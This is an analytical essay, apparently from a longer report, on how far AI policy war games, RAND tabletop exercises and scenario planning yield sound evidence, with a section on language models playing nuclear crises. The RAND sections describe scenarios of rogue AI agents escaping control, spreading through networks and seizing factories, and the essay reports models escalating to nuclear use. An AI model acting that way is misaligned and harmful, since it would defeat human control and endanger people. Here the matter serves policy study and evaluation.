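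The briefing requires each team to assign all its talent every round, so a team can move researchers to products but cannot stop work. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. A facilitator might allow a team to do the same, but a group that follows the written rules will never pause, and an observer could easily mistake this for evidence that real companies never would.

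The dice matter too. Suppose that a transformative technology is four steps up the tree, that a team can attempt one step a round with five units of talent, and that it needs one success each time. The chance of finishing in four rounds depends on a number that the designers could easily have set differently:

| | A 5 or 6 succeeds | Only a 6 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One step, with five units of talent | 87% | 60% |
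| All four steps in four rounds | 57% | 13% |

With the easier dice, AGI arrives in more than half of these games, probably before the teams have agreed on a treaty. With the harder dice, the teams usually have longer to negotiate. A facilitator who had seen only the first version might conclude that diplomacy is too slow for AI, even though that result depends on the dice.

The moderator's rulings have a similar effect. In the Paris game, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players chose the ban, so it is some evidence about what people like them would do, but the link between the ban and an invasion was the moderator's judgement. It may well be right, but even if an invasion followed a ban in every game he ran, that would only show that he applied the same judgement each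 time.

Players notice this weakness. A commenter on *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, who had also played a war game about the future of AI that lasted six hours or more, wished the simulation had responded accurately to creative strategies, but the game master only had time for quick, improvised decisions. The commenter thought a 90-minute game had taught about as much as the longer one.

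Players' preconceptions and assigned roles can also shape the result. People who don't know how a company's board works may imitate the ruthless chief executives they have seen in films. Avin and colleagues also cite research in which people given the same information interpreted it differently depending on which side they had been assigned. Real officials do this too, so it may make a game more realistic, but it is hard to tell how much of a team's suspicion comes from the role and how much from the situation.

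### Changing one thing at a time

The obvious remedy is to change only one part of the game. CNA (2019), an American research organisation, reported on a game about water that was run twice with different players. In both runs, the Pakistan team kept its distance from outside powers and concentrated on its own economy and water supply, while the Indian and Bangladeshi teams made their decisions mainly on the basis of domestic politics. CNA concluded that the two groups of players differed mainly in tactics and that the larger forces driving the countries stayed the same.

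This makes it less likely that the result came from a few unusual individuals. But both groups played the same game, so the similarity could come from the real interests of these countries or from how the designers described them. CNA warned that "the game controller is a player", so a full test would need to change the controller as well.

To find out how the rules affect the outcome, designers have to vary them. Suppose ten groups played Intelligence Rising with its normal rules, and nine ended up in a reckless race. Another ten played without the rule that a lead in power wins the game. If nine of these groups also raced, that rule is probably not the cause, but if only three did, it probably is. If six did, the difference could easily be luck, and the designers would need to run many more games.

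Gruetzemacher and colleagues list "alternative conditions" games, which compare decisions made in different circumstances, among the main types used to inform policy. They place Intelligence Rising closer to teaching games. Because its form stayed largely the same throughout the period they studied, their 43 games cannot show how much of a pattern, however frequent, came from the rules and how much from the players' behaviour.

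In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of formal games, adding new considerations as he goes, and works out what each side would do. When he includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, loss of control over AI or its spread to more countries, the two sides can have reason to cooperate on stopping that spread. So whether the model predicts cooperation depends partly on what it assumes about risk. Designers of played games would want to look for the same kind of dependence, although real people, unlike the players in a model, often don't follow the logic of their pay-offs.

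A perfect experiment could show that teams race because a lead brings lasting power in the game, but not whether a lead in AI brings lasting power in reality. To find that out, the designers need evidence from outside the game, such as how quickly rivals have caught up with past leaders.

The main obstacle is the number of games needed. Testing two versions of one rule with two kinds of players and two facilitators requires eight combinations. At ten games each, that is 80 games, nearly twice as many as the Intelligence Rising team studied over four years.

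### Games played by language models

Language models can play 80 games overnight, with no need to bring players together or repeat the rules. Designers can then change one line of the instructions and run all 80 again.

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with the CIA, built Snow Globe to run open-ended war games, in which players can describe any action in words instead of choosing from a list. According to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, people have played alongside or against personas simulated by a language model. The first jointly designed game took place in April 2025. The project uses war games to study how people and AI could work together in intelligence analysis. For this purpose, the game needs real people whose work with the AI resembles what they would do in the office, but the personas don't have to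 behave like real foreign leaders.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give in, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

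These results are worrying if governments plan to take advice from such models in a crisis. They are much weaker evidence about what human leaders would do. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several serious crises, so a model that uses one in nearly every game is a poor imitation of those states' leaders. Human players don't face real consequences either, and may be more reckless in a game than in office. But they at least have experience of institutions, careers and fear, while a model's choices come from patterns in text that includes a good deal of strategic theory and fiction about nuclear war.

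Running the game more times does not solve this problem. Suppose that a model escalates in 80 per cent of runs and that real officials would do so in 30 per cent of similar crises. With 100 independent runs, the standard error, which measures the effect of chance on the estimate, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. With 10,000 runs it falls to 0.4 points, but the result would still be about 50 points too high as an estimate of how often officials escalate. Thousands of runs are also less varied than they seem, because the same model plays every time. Adding models from other companies helps only a little if they were trained on much the same text.

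The results may not hold for newer models, either. Developers have already released successors to all three models Payne used, and a new version may be more cautious or more aggressive for reasons unrelated to world politics.

For now, language models are more useful for finding out which rules are worth testing with people. A designer could have models play Intelligence Rising a thousand times with different dice, winning conditions and technology trees. If allowing teams to pause changed the outcome in most runs, while the value of propaganda made no difference, the designer could use the next 20 sessions with human players to test the pause. These runs might still miss a rule that matters only to people, such as whether players can talk privately over lunch.

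## What happens when players face a simulated AI crisis?

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, all the players act as senior American government officials who learn that an AI crisis has begun and must advise the president. There are no rival teams and no way to win. RAND runs the exercises to find out what such officials would wish they had prepared.

### How the exercise works

RAND had already used the "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 version about an imagined conflict between Iran and the United States. RAND ran this version six times in five months, revising it as it went.

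The AI version lasts two hours. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each player represents one department but doesn't have to imitate its current head.

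In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and takes questions. The players then discuss what they want to achieve, consider options from their fictional staff and try to agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. At the end, they review their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what the government could have done to prevent it or limit the damage.

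RAND writes both turns beforehand, so this is a tabletop exercise, not a war game. Each scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

Smith and colleagues think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly through laws passed in advance. They expect American policy to develop in response to incidents. They therefore use their exercises to find out which judgements the players' advice depended on, what capabilities the players lacked, and which plans, or "playbooks", somebody should already have written.

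### The attack on Los Angeles

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. It opens after a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

All four groups argued about who was responsible for the attack, because each answer called for a different response. An attack by China would be an act of war, and the players wanted to respond forcefully enough to stop China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had acted on its own, the United States would immediately need China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread, which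 it could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

An invented example shows how much it can be worth to know the attacker. Suppose the committee puts the chance of a Chinese attack at 50 per cent, terrorists at 20 and a rogue AI at 30, and scores two responses:

| Response | China did it | Terrorists did it | A rogue AI did it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 80 | 20 | 0 | 44 |
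| Work with China | 10 | 70 | 80 | 43 |

The committee has almost no reason to prefer one response to the other. If it could identify the attacker before choosing, its expected score would be 0.5 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.3 × 80, or 78. Identifying the attacker, which security specialists call attribution, is worth 34 points here. It would be worth much less if it took a month, or if one response worked fairly well against every attacker.

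The players looked for measures of that second kind and called them "no-regret" options. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures make sense whoever the attacker is, although the government would still regret cutting off a hospital's data centre if it turned out that it had not been compromised.

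Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive action. Every group considered shutting down vulnerable machines, then realised that it did not know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could shut them down. With nothing better to go on, the players started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

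### The attacker is an AI

A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories, and nobody knows why.

All the groups now considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and wished the two governments already had a private channel for discussing a rogue AI. They also all wanted to attack the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the world's telecommunications, so the government could not trust the channels it would use to organise any of this.

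The AI never communicated with the players, so they had to guess what it wanted. They asked for a better understanding of what might motivate a rogue AI, and for rules of engagement for fighting one. In the two groups that discussed how to guide the public, some players thought the government might ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Others objected that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

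Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage, so they stressed what the government would have to build before a crisis. Because Smith and colleagues report the players' arguments but not each group's final advice, readers can't tell how many groups would have confronted China over an attack it had not launched.

### When players believe that time is short

In Cyber Surprise, a scenario RAND ran six times in 2025, players also had to act without knowing who was responsible, but they had more reason to hurry. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, American intelligence learns that China has built an AI called LING MAO that can find and repair weaknesses in software. As China begins to use it, the United States loses its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American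 factories, banks and telecommunications, and others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China but does not rule out a third party or an AI beyond its operators' control.

Many players favoured aggressive action. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using America's remaining access to Chinese networks before that access disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". Yet the players had no reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do, or even how far comparable American models had progressed.

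In cyber war games described by The Republic of Agora (2025), by contrast, players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack. The difference probably comes from what players lost by waiting. In Cyber Surprise, each day of delay closed off more of America's options, so players who were unsure could still conclude that they had to act at once.

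Nobody played China, however, so the players who proposed sabotage never had to deal with its response. In *Red Kraken*, a game run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, members of two House committees played the US government against an AI agent playing China's. Its designers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent may be a poor imitation of China's leaders, but if RAND added an opponent of some kind, it could find out whether players still favoured sabotage after the other side had retaliated.

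*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario that involves no attack. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and asks for government support.

The players' advice depended mainly on whether they believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who believed it wanted to act fast, bypassing normal government procedures, and more seriously considered options that could destabilize relations with China. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. Both groups had heard the same briefing, so RAND's scenario did not determine their advice. Better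 information about first-mover advantage could have changed some players' minds.

### Needs that recur

In October and November 2026, RAND published four reports that each combine the results of several games. They cover societal warfare (7 games), economic effects (26), loss of control of AI (26) and games in or about Europe (17). Adding these numbers would count some games more than once, because the Business and Civil Society scenario appears in both the economic and loss-of-control reports. The loss-of-control report also includes Cyber Surprise, as well as a European energy scenario that probably supplied some of the 17 European games. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in roughly the first year, and RAND now refers to "hundreds" of simulations. The reports don't make clear how many separate groups asked for any one thing.

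Still, the scenarios differ a lot. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then turns to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence in time to respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* deals with mass unemployment, falling tax revenue and AI companies that grow powerful enough to resist governments.

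RAND Europe and two partners also used the format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 in each country. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable model with open weights appears, so restricting FlowGPT no longer solves the problem.

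Three needs come up repeatedly:

| Scenario | Who is responsible? | What can the AI do? | Which plans were missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | China, terrorists or an AI acting alone | Players wanted experts who could analyse the AI quickly. | Shutting down infrastructure, informing the public, cooperating with other countries |
| Cyber Surprise | China, an AI out of control or a third party | Players knew little about LING MAO or its American equivalents. | Protecting infrastructure, limiting economic damage, working with allies |
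| Two Moonshots | No attack | Players could not check the company's claim to have AGI. | A framework for dealings between the government and AI companies |
| Societal Warfare | Protesters, a foreign state or both | RAND recommends that the government see more of what developers are doing. | Managing risks and responding to incidents |
| Economic scenarios | No attack | RAND recommends independent tests in place of companies' own reports. | Dealing with dominant AI companies, from sharing information to emergency intervention |
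| European exercises | Criminals | Governments had to rely on the developer's own account. | Deciding when an AI incident becomes a national crisis |

Attribution matters only when there is a hidden attacker. The other two needs appear in all six rows, so they are better candidates for preparation that is useful whatever happens.

Governments would find it hard to get the information they need about AI systems. As players in Robot Insurgency noted, most people with the right skills work for AI companies, so a government may need help from the company it is investigating. In the European exercises, the government had also funded that company, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers.

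The most useful plans would specify when they take effect. European officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. The economic report recommends emergency spending powers that the government can use once job losses pass a set level. Such thresholds are signposts that trigger an action, like the one in the ministry's plan to license models that reach a certain level of hacking skill.

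### Why prepare for several crises at once?

Suppose a government is considering four possible AI crises, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening. For 10 million euros, it could write a plan for one crisis that would save 100 million if that crisis happened. The expected saving is 5 million, so the plan is not worth its cost, and the same is true of a plan for any of the other three. But a single plan that saved 100 million in any of the four crises would have an expected saving of 4 × 0.05 × 100, or 20 million. The government could justify that plan without deciding which crisis was most likely.

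The common plan can also be less effective than a specialised one and still be worth writing, as long as it saves more than 50 million in each crisis. At 50 million, its expected saving would equal its cost. "Coordinate with AI companies" is probably too general to save that much. A plan that names the official who calls the developer, the information the developer must hand over and the legal power to demand it would be useful in most of the scenarios in the table.

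RAND's games did not involve calculations of this kind. The players did not have to work within a budget, so they could ask for backup systems, shutdown switches and a team of AI analysts without having to choose among them. But the games provide a list of measures that analysts could test with robust decision making.

### How good is the evidence?

RAND describes its aims modestly. Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view, say their list of capabilities is not exhaustive, and plan to judge which policies are best only after running each scenario enough times. Girven says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", but he also thinks the sessions are building up evidence about how people reason about AGI. That claim goes further than preparedness, and a list of what players asked for does not show how well they reasoned.

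Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations rather than officials who would handle a real crisis, and only seven were current or former principals. The third group had eleven analysts, nine of them junior, and one government staff member, while the fourth had eleven current or former officials and no analysts. Comparing these two groups would have given some idea of whether officials and analysts want different things, but Smith and colleagues mostly combine the results.

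RAND invited officials whose work involved AI or national security, who had expressed interest in AI, or whom earlier invitees had recommended. This was a sensible way to get an informed discussion, but people who think the risks are exaggerated may have been less willing to spend two hours playing, so it is not surprising that the players agreed on the need to prepare.

RAND's analysts also had some discretion in turning the discussions into findings. Notetakers recorded the capabilities and playbooks that players requested and those that the discussion implied. For example, players worried about the side effects of emergency measures, and Smith and colleagues inferred a need for more research on those effects. They do not report whether a second team would have produced the same list from the same notes. For the economic report, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then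 reviewed the results for accuracy.

The notetakers were looking for missing playbooks, so they were almost certain to find some. Players who have just improvised for two hours will naturally wish somebody had written a plan. Repeated findings of missing playbooks are weaker evidence as a result, since all the scenarios in the table used the same format and RAND was involved in every one.

*Inverted Rook* (2026), another RAND exercise, provides a rough comparison because it has no AI crisis. In it, security officials, emergency managers and infrastructure operators deal with disruption at home during a war with China. RAND again concluded that the country needs playbooks and clearer legal authority, and that it may not know at first who is responsible. The recommendations may recur because these preparations are useful in almost any crisis, in which case governments should make them even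 if AI progress stalls. Exercises of this kind may also produce such recommendations whatever the subject.

Other recommendations follow closely from the scenario. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) put 119 players in ten groups through a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus, and the players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. In Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control and gave the players an AI that had already spread worldwide. The second turn largely determined the players' conclusion that it was almost too late to respond. That conclusion is weak evidence of how likely such an AI is, though attacks by AI agents on outside systems seem less far-fetched since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

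A few findings go beyond what a game can show. According to the summary of the Societal Warfare games, players "found" that hostile propaganda succeeds because its targets already distrust the government and AI companies. But nobody in the games played the public or read any propaganda as an ordinary citizen would, and RAND had written the public's grievances into the scenario. The finding is therefore an informed opinion about the real world, and researchers would need surveys or experiments to test it.

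Smith and colleagues are considering changes to Robot Insurgency that could produce better evidence. In future runs, some players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or may start with better-protected infrastructure. Others may receive a finished playbook to criticise. If RAND assigned groups to these versions at random, it could compare their decisions with those of groups that had no such help. Groups that learned the attacker's identity within minutes might agree on a response much sooner. If they still spent the first turn arguing about China, faster attribution would be less useful than the players in the first four runs believed.

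## Do scenarios and games improve people's judgement?

By 1981, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies said they used scenario planning, but hardly anyone had tested whether it improved their managers' judgement. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reviewed the literature in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* and found only three experiments, all with students.

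Most of the other evidence consists of success stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how a scenario about a deregulated global market convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. The story does not show what they would have done without it. One field study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but as Phadnis and colleagues point out, successful companies may be more likely to use scenario planning.

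Leading researchers still strongly recommend scenario planning. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) call it "critical for strategists" in times of radical uncertainty. Two of the six authors, Shardul Phadnis and Paul Schoemaker, have also tested scenarios in experiments, with more modest results.

"Better judgement" can mean several things. After a day of scenarios about AI, the officials at the ministry that is considering a licence might:

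- think of dangers they had overlooked;
- give better calibrated probabilities, so that events they call 20 per cent likely happen about one time in five;
- choose a better policy;
- react faster when something unexpected happens.

An exercise can achieve one of these without the others. Officials who think of ten new dangers may go on to overestimate all ten.

### Imagining more futures

Scenarios make people take more possibilities seriously, sometimes too seriously. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. According to a review on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise. Afterwards they thought every outcome was more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to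 158 per cent.

An invented example shows how this can happen. An official estimates what will cause the first serious AI incident of the next three years, if there is one. She spends a morning imagining each kind of incident in detail, without learning any new facts, and then repeats the estimate.

| Outcome | Before | After | After, rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse an open model | 10% | 25% | 19% |
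| Thieves steal a closed model and use it | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| An AI agent escapes its operators' control | 5% | 15% | 12% |
| No serious incident | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| Total | 100% | 130% | 100% |

Each new figure seems reasonable by itself, because the official was thinking about only one outcome at a time. But the four figures add up to 130 per cent, which is impossible because only one of the outcomes can happen. Dividing each figure by 1.3 corrects the total but still leaves the chance of some incident too high, at 46 per cent compared with 20 per cent before the exercise. Suppose that protection against misuse costs 15 million euros and would save 100 million if misuse came first. It is worth buying if the chance of misuse coming first is above 15 per cent, so the official would have rejected it before the exercise but would buy it afterwards, even with the rescaled figures.

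Her first estimates may have been too low, and imagining the details may have reminded her of real dangers. But Tetlock's experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence of error than the total of 158 per cent, because an event with a 30 per cent chance usually doesn't happen, and the experiments covered only two countries.

The experts who made the worst errors were specialists in the country concerned whom Tetlock called "foxes", open-minded people who draw on many ideas. In the rest of his research, foxes predicted better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but here the hedgehogs avoided the error by dismissing the odd scenarios. Most organisers of an AI exercise would want to invite open-minded specialists like these foxes.

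The organisers can also influence what people imagine. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates. When researchers first gave participants real but one-sided views of the business environment, those participants saw the future very differently and wrote different scenarios. A briefing at the start of a workshop could have the same effect, whether or not the facilitator intends it.

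Forecasts also depend on which scenarios people see. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast demand for products and the level of a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts, higher for the best case and lower for the worst, although that scenario should not have affected their answers. Two-axis grids, which are built from opposite extremes, may well have the same effect on their readers.

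### Do probabilities become more accurate?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether scenarios make people more or less confident in their forecasts. In Schoemaker's *Multiple scenario development* (1993), MBA students forecast quantities such as their company's profit margin or market share and gave a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, so they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities 50 years ahead, including world population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Schoemaker had no control group, or because his students knew more about what they were forecasting.

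Even a reliable fall in confidence would help only people who were overconfident. Suppose managers give 100 ranges, each meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure. If only 50 contain it, the managers should widen their ranges. If 90 already do, wider ranges would only be less informative.

Schoemaker thinks scenarios work by using one bias to counteract another. People overestimate how likely detailed stories are, which can offset their overconfidence in a single forecast. That is plausible, but the two errors need not be the same size, and for Tetlock's experts the correction clearly went too far.

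A better test is to compare people's probability estimates with what happens. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports such a test from a contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of scenario training, the same amount of probability training, or no training. The volunteers then forecast world events over several months, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012, and the researchers scored 85 questions.

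They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The first-year averages for questions that stayed open at least a month were:

| Forecasters | Time of forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
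|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | First week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Working alone | Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams | First week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams | Last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Overall, people with scenario training forecast significantly better than people with none, and people with probability training did even better. Mellers and colleagues kept only probability training for the second year. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), a later study of four years of tournaments, found that less than an hour of training in avoiding common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent.

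This is the best evidence that thinking in scenarios can make probabilities more accurate, and Tetlock was one of the researchers. It does not contradict his earlier result, because the trainers taught people to imagine more futures but also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Ordinary scenario workshops often leave probabilities out, so their participants never get the warning about them. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average and were much easier to check than most questions about AI. None required a forecast of the world in 2035.

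A planner who mainly wants better probabilities should therefore choose probability training, which teaches people to start from how often similar events have happened and to average several estimates. It costs much less than a set of scenarios. Asking people to argue against their own view may also help. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in which giving reasons against a favoured hypothesis affected people's confidence more than giving reasons for it, and in which people seemed unlikely to look for opposing reasons unless asked.

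### Do people choose better?

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate students of management. Students who used scenarios were less prone to framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded. For example, people may accept a policy that "protects 90 of 100 hospitals" and reject one that "leaves 10 of 100 hospitals exposed". Scenario planning also had a more positive effect on the students' decision quality than traditional planning tools did.

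The result on framing is useful because it is reasonable to expect decision-makers to be consistent. The result on decision quality is weaker because, as Phadnis and colleagues note, the students rated their own decisions. People who put more effort into a decision may feel better about it even if it is no better.

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios in three workshops for American transport agencies, which had to choose investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The experts who took part included company owners, transport executives and government planners. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. Participants gave their views a few days before the workshop, after a morning on their own scenario, and after hearing about all the scenarios.

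At a state transport department, 55 per cent of the judgements changed between the first and last questionnaires. At an ocean port, 69 per cent changed, but average confidence barely moved, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent, because the experts had changed their minds in both directions.

After the morning session, the experts' views had shifted to fit their own scenarios. At the port, when experts changed their judgement of an investment that was useful in their scenario, they became more favourable 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for all changed judgements. When the investment was wasteful in their scenario, they became less favourable 69 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent overall. Experts who had been certain at the start changed about 36 per cent of their judgements, compared with 71 per cent for the port's experts as a whole.

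This result matters for AI exercises because they often present a single crisis. An official who spends two hours on a cyberattack may come away favouring network defences, and one who spends them on an engineered virus may favour laboratories, though neither has learned which danger is more likely. A ministry that wants balanced advice should show its officials several crises before asking them what to buy.

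After the third workshop, at a federal agency, experts favoured flexibility more than before. The share of cases in which they recommended the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 per cent. This is encouraging for adaptive policies such as the ministry's trigger for licensing. But flexibility has drawbacks, and nobody yet knows whether the more flexible investments will turn out better.

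None of the three workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice. The experts also spent a day discussing the investments with well-informed colleagues, which can change minds without any scenarios. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters in teams were much more accurate than those working alone. The statistics are also less certain than they look, because the 351 pairs of answers in the third workshop came from only 27 people, who each judged 13 types of infrastructure, and answers from the same person tend to be alike.

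Scenarios can therefore change what experts recommend, but these studies do not show that the new recommendations are better.

### Do people react faster to surprise?

The laboratory study *Overcoming strategic persistence* comes closest to testing this. Players ran a simulated business over several rounds and had to change strategy partway through to succeed. Those who had analysed several scenarios found it easier to switch, apparently because the scenarios helped them believe in a new strategy. The size of the benefit depended on how well the players had done before.

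The researchers designed the simulation so that players always needed to switch strategies. In a real business, a bad quarter may be a temporary setback, and a manager who abandons a good strategy too readily also loses money. A fuller test would include some games in which the right response was to keep the same strategy. The study measured whether players changed course in a simulated business, while officials in a real emergency also face legal limits, tired colleagues and contradictory reports.

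Even people with accurate probabilities need this kind of readiness. One question in the forecasting tournament asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 per cent, roughly the share of four-month periods in which such clashes had occurred. They lowered their estimates as the weeks passed, but on 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.

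Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, about the same as a constant forecast of 15 per cent. Untrained people working alone scored 1.31, equivalent to a constant forecast of about 19 per cent. The trained teams may still have given the better forecast, since events with a 15 per cent chance sometimes happen. But a coast guard that had prepared only for likely events would have been unprepared for this one.

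### Does acting out a conflict help to predict it?

Games with assigned roles may help with the narrower task of predicting what the parties to a conflict will decide. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong gave volunteers disguised descriptions of real conflicts. Some predicted the outcome, while others acted out the conflict in the parties' roles. The role-players' decisions matched the real ones considerably more often than the unaided predictions did.

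This supports the main reason for using live players instead of a single author. People responding to one another may arrive at a refusal or compromise that nobody would expect from reading the description. But Green and Armstrong used only a few conflicts and chose them themselves, which led to the objection that other conflicts might have favoured other methods. Green later added cases of the kind that game theorists preferred, and role-play still did better. Even so, running the same few conflicts a hundred times reveals little about other kinds of conflict.

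The result is also hard to extend to AI. The volunteers worked from descriptions of real past situations, so the researchers could check their answers. The designers of a game about AGI have to guess what the technology can do, and if they guess wrong, even players who respond realistically will forecast poorly.

### What evaluations of AI exercises measure

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' paper on lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising relies on the reflections of the three senior facilitators, who described, among other things, how running the game had changed their views. The paper describes an evaluation of the players, by Mani and colleagues, as forthcoming.

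The facilitators' views changed a good deal. They became much more worried about an AI race, especially that it could lead directly to war. They came to see agreements that guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states as critical to a good outcome, and they grew more willing to accept China "winning" the race under such an agreement. These conclusions may be wise, but the game was not the only influence on the facilitators, who also lived through four years of rapid progress in AI. There was also no comparison group of similar experts who had not taken part in the game.

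The facilitators also admit that they were emotionally unprepared when a product showing tremendous progress appeared with little warning, even though they had been playing through such advances for years. They say they were still able to revise their expectations and redirect their work. This is a plausible description of what rehearsal can do, but it comes from three people judging themselves.

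The effect of these games on players will be hard to evaluate. One purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and a survey could easily show that players leave more worried. Whether that improves their judgement depends on how worried they should have been. The facilitators also noticed that people in later games arrived knowing more about AI risk and played their roles more confidently, so comparing them with earlier players would partly measure what the later players had learned elsewhere.

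Players' own reports of what they learned are also weak evidence that their judgement improved. Tetlock's experts could truthfully have said that the exercise had opened their minds, even though it had made their probabilities incoherent. The requests that RAND recorded in its "Day After" exercises don't show whether the players would handle the next crisis better than colleagues who had not taken part.

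A fair test would randomly assign officials to either a game or a briefing with the same length, facts and discussion time. Some weeks later, both groups would forecast AI developments that the organisers could check within a year. Both groups would also respond to a simulated crisis different from the one in the game, and independent judges would score their decisions without knowing who had played the game.

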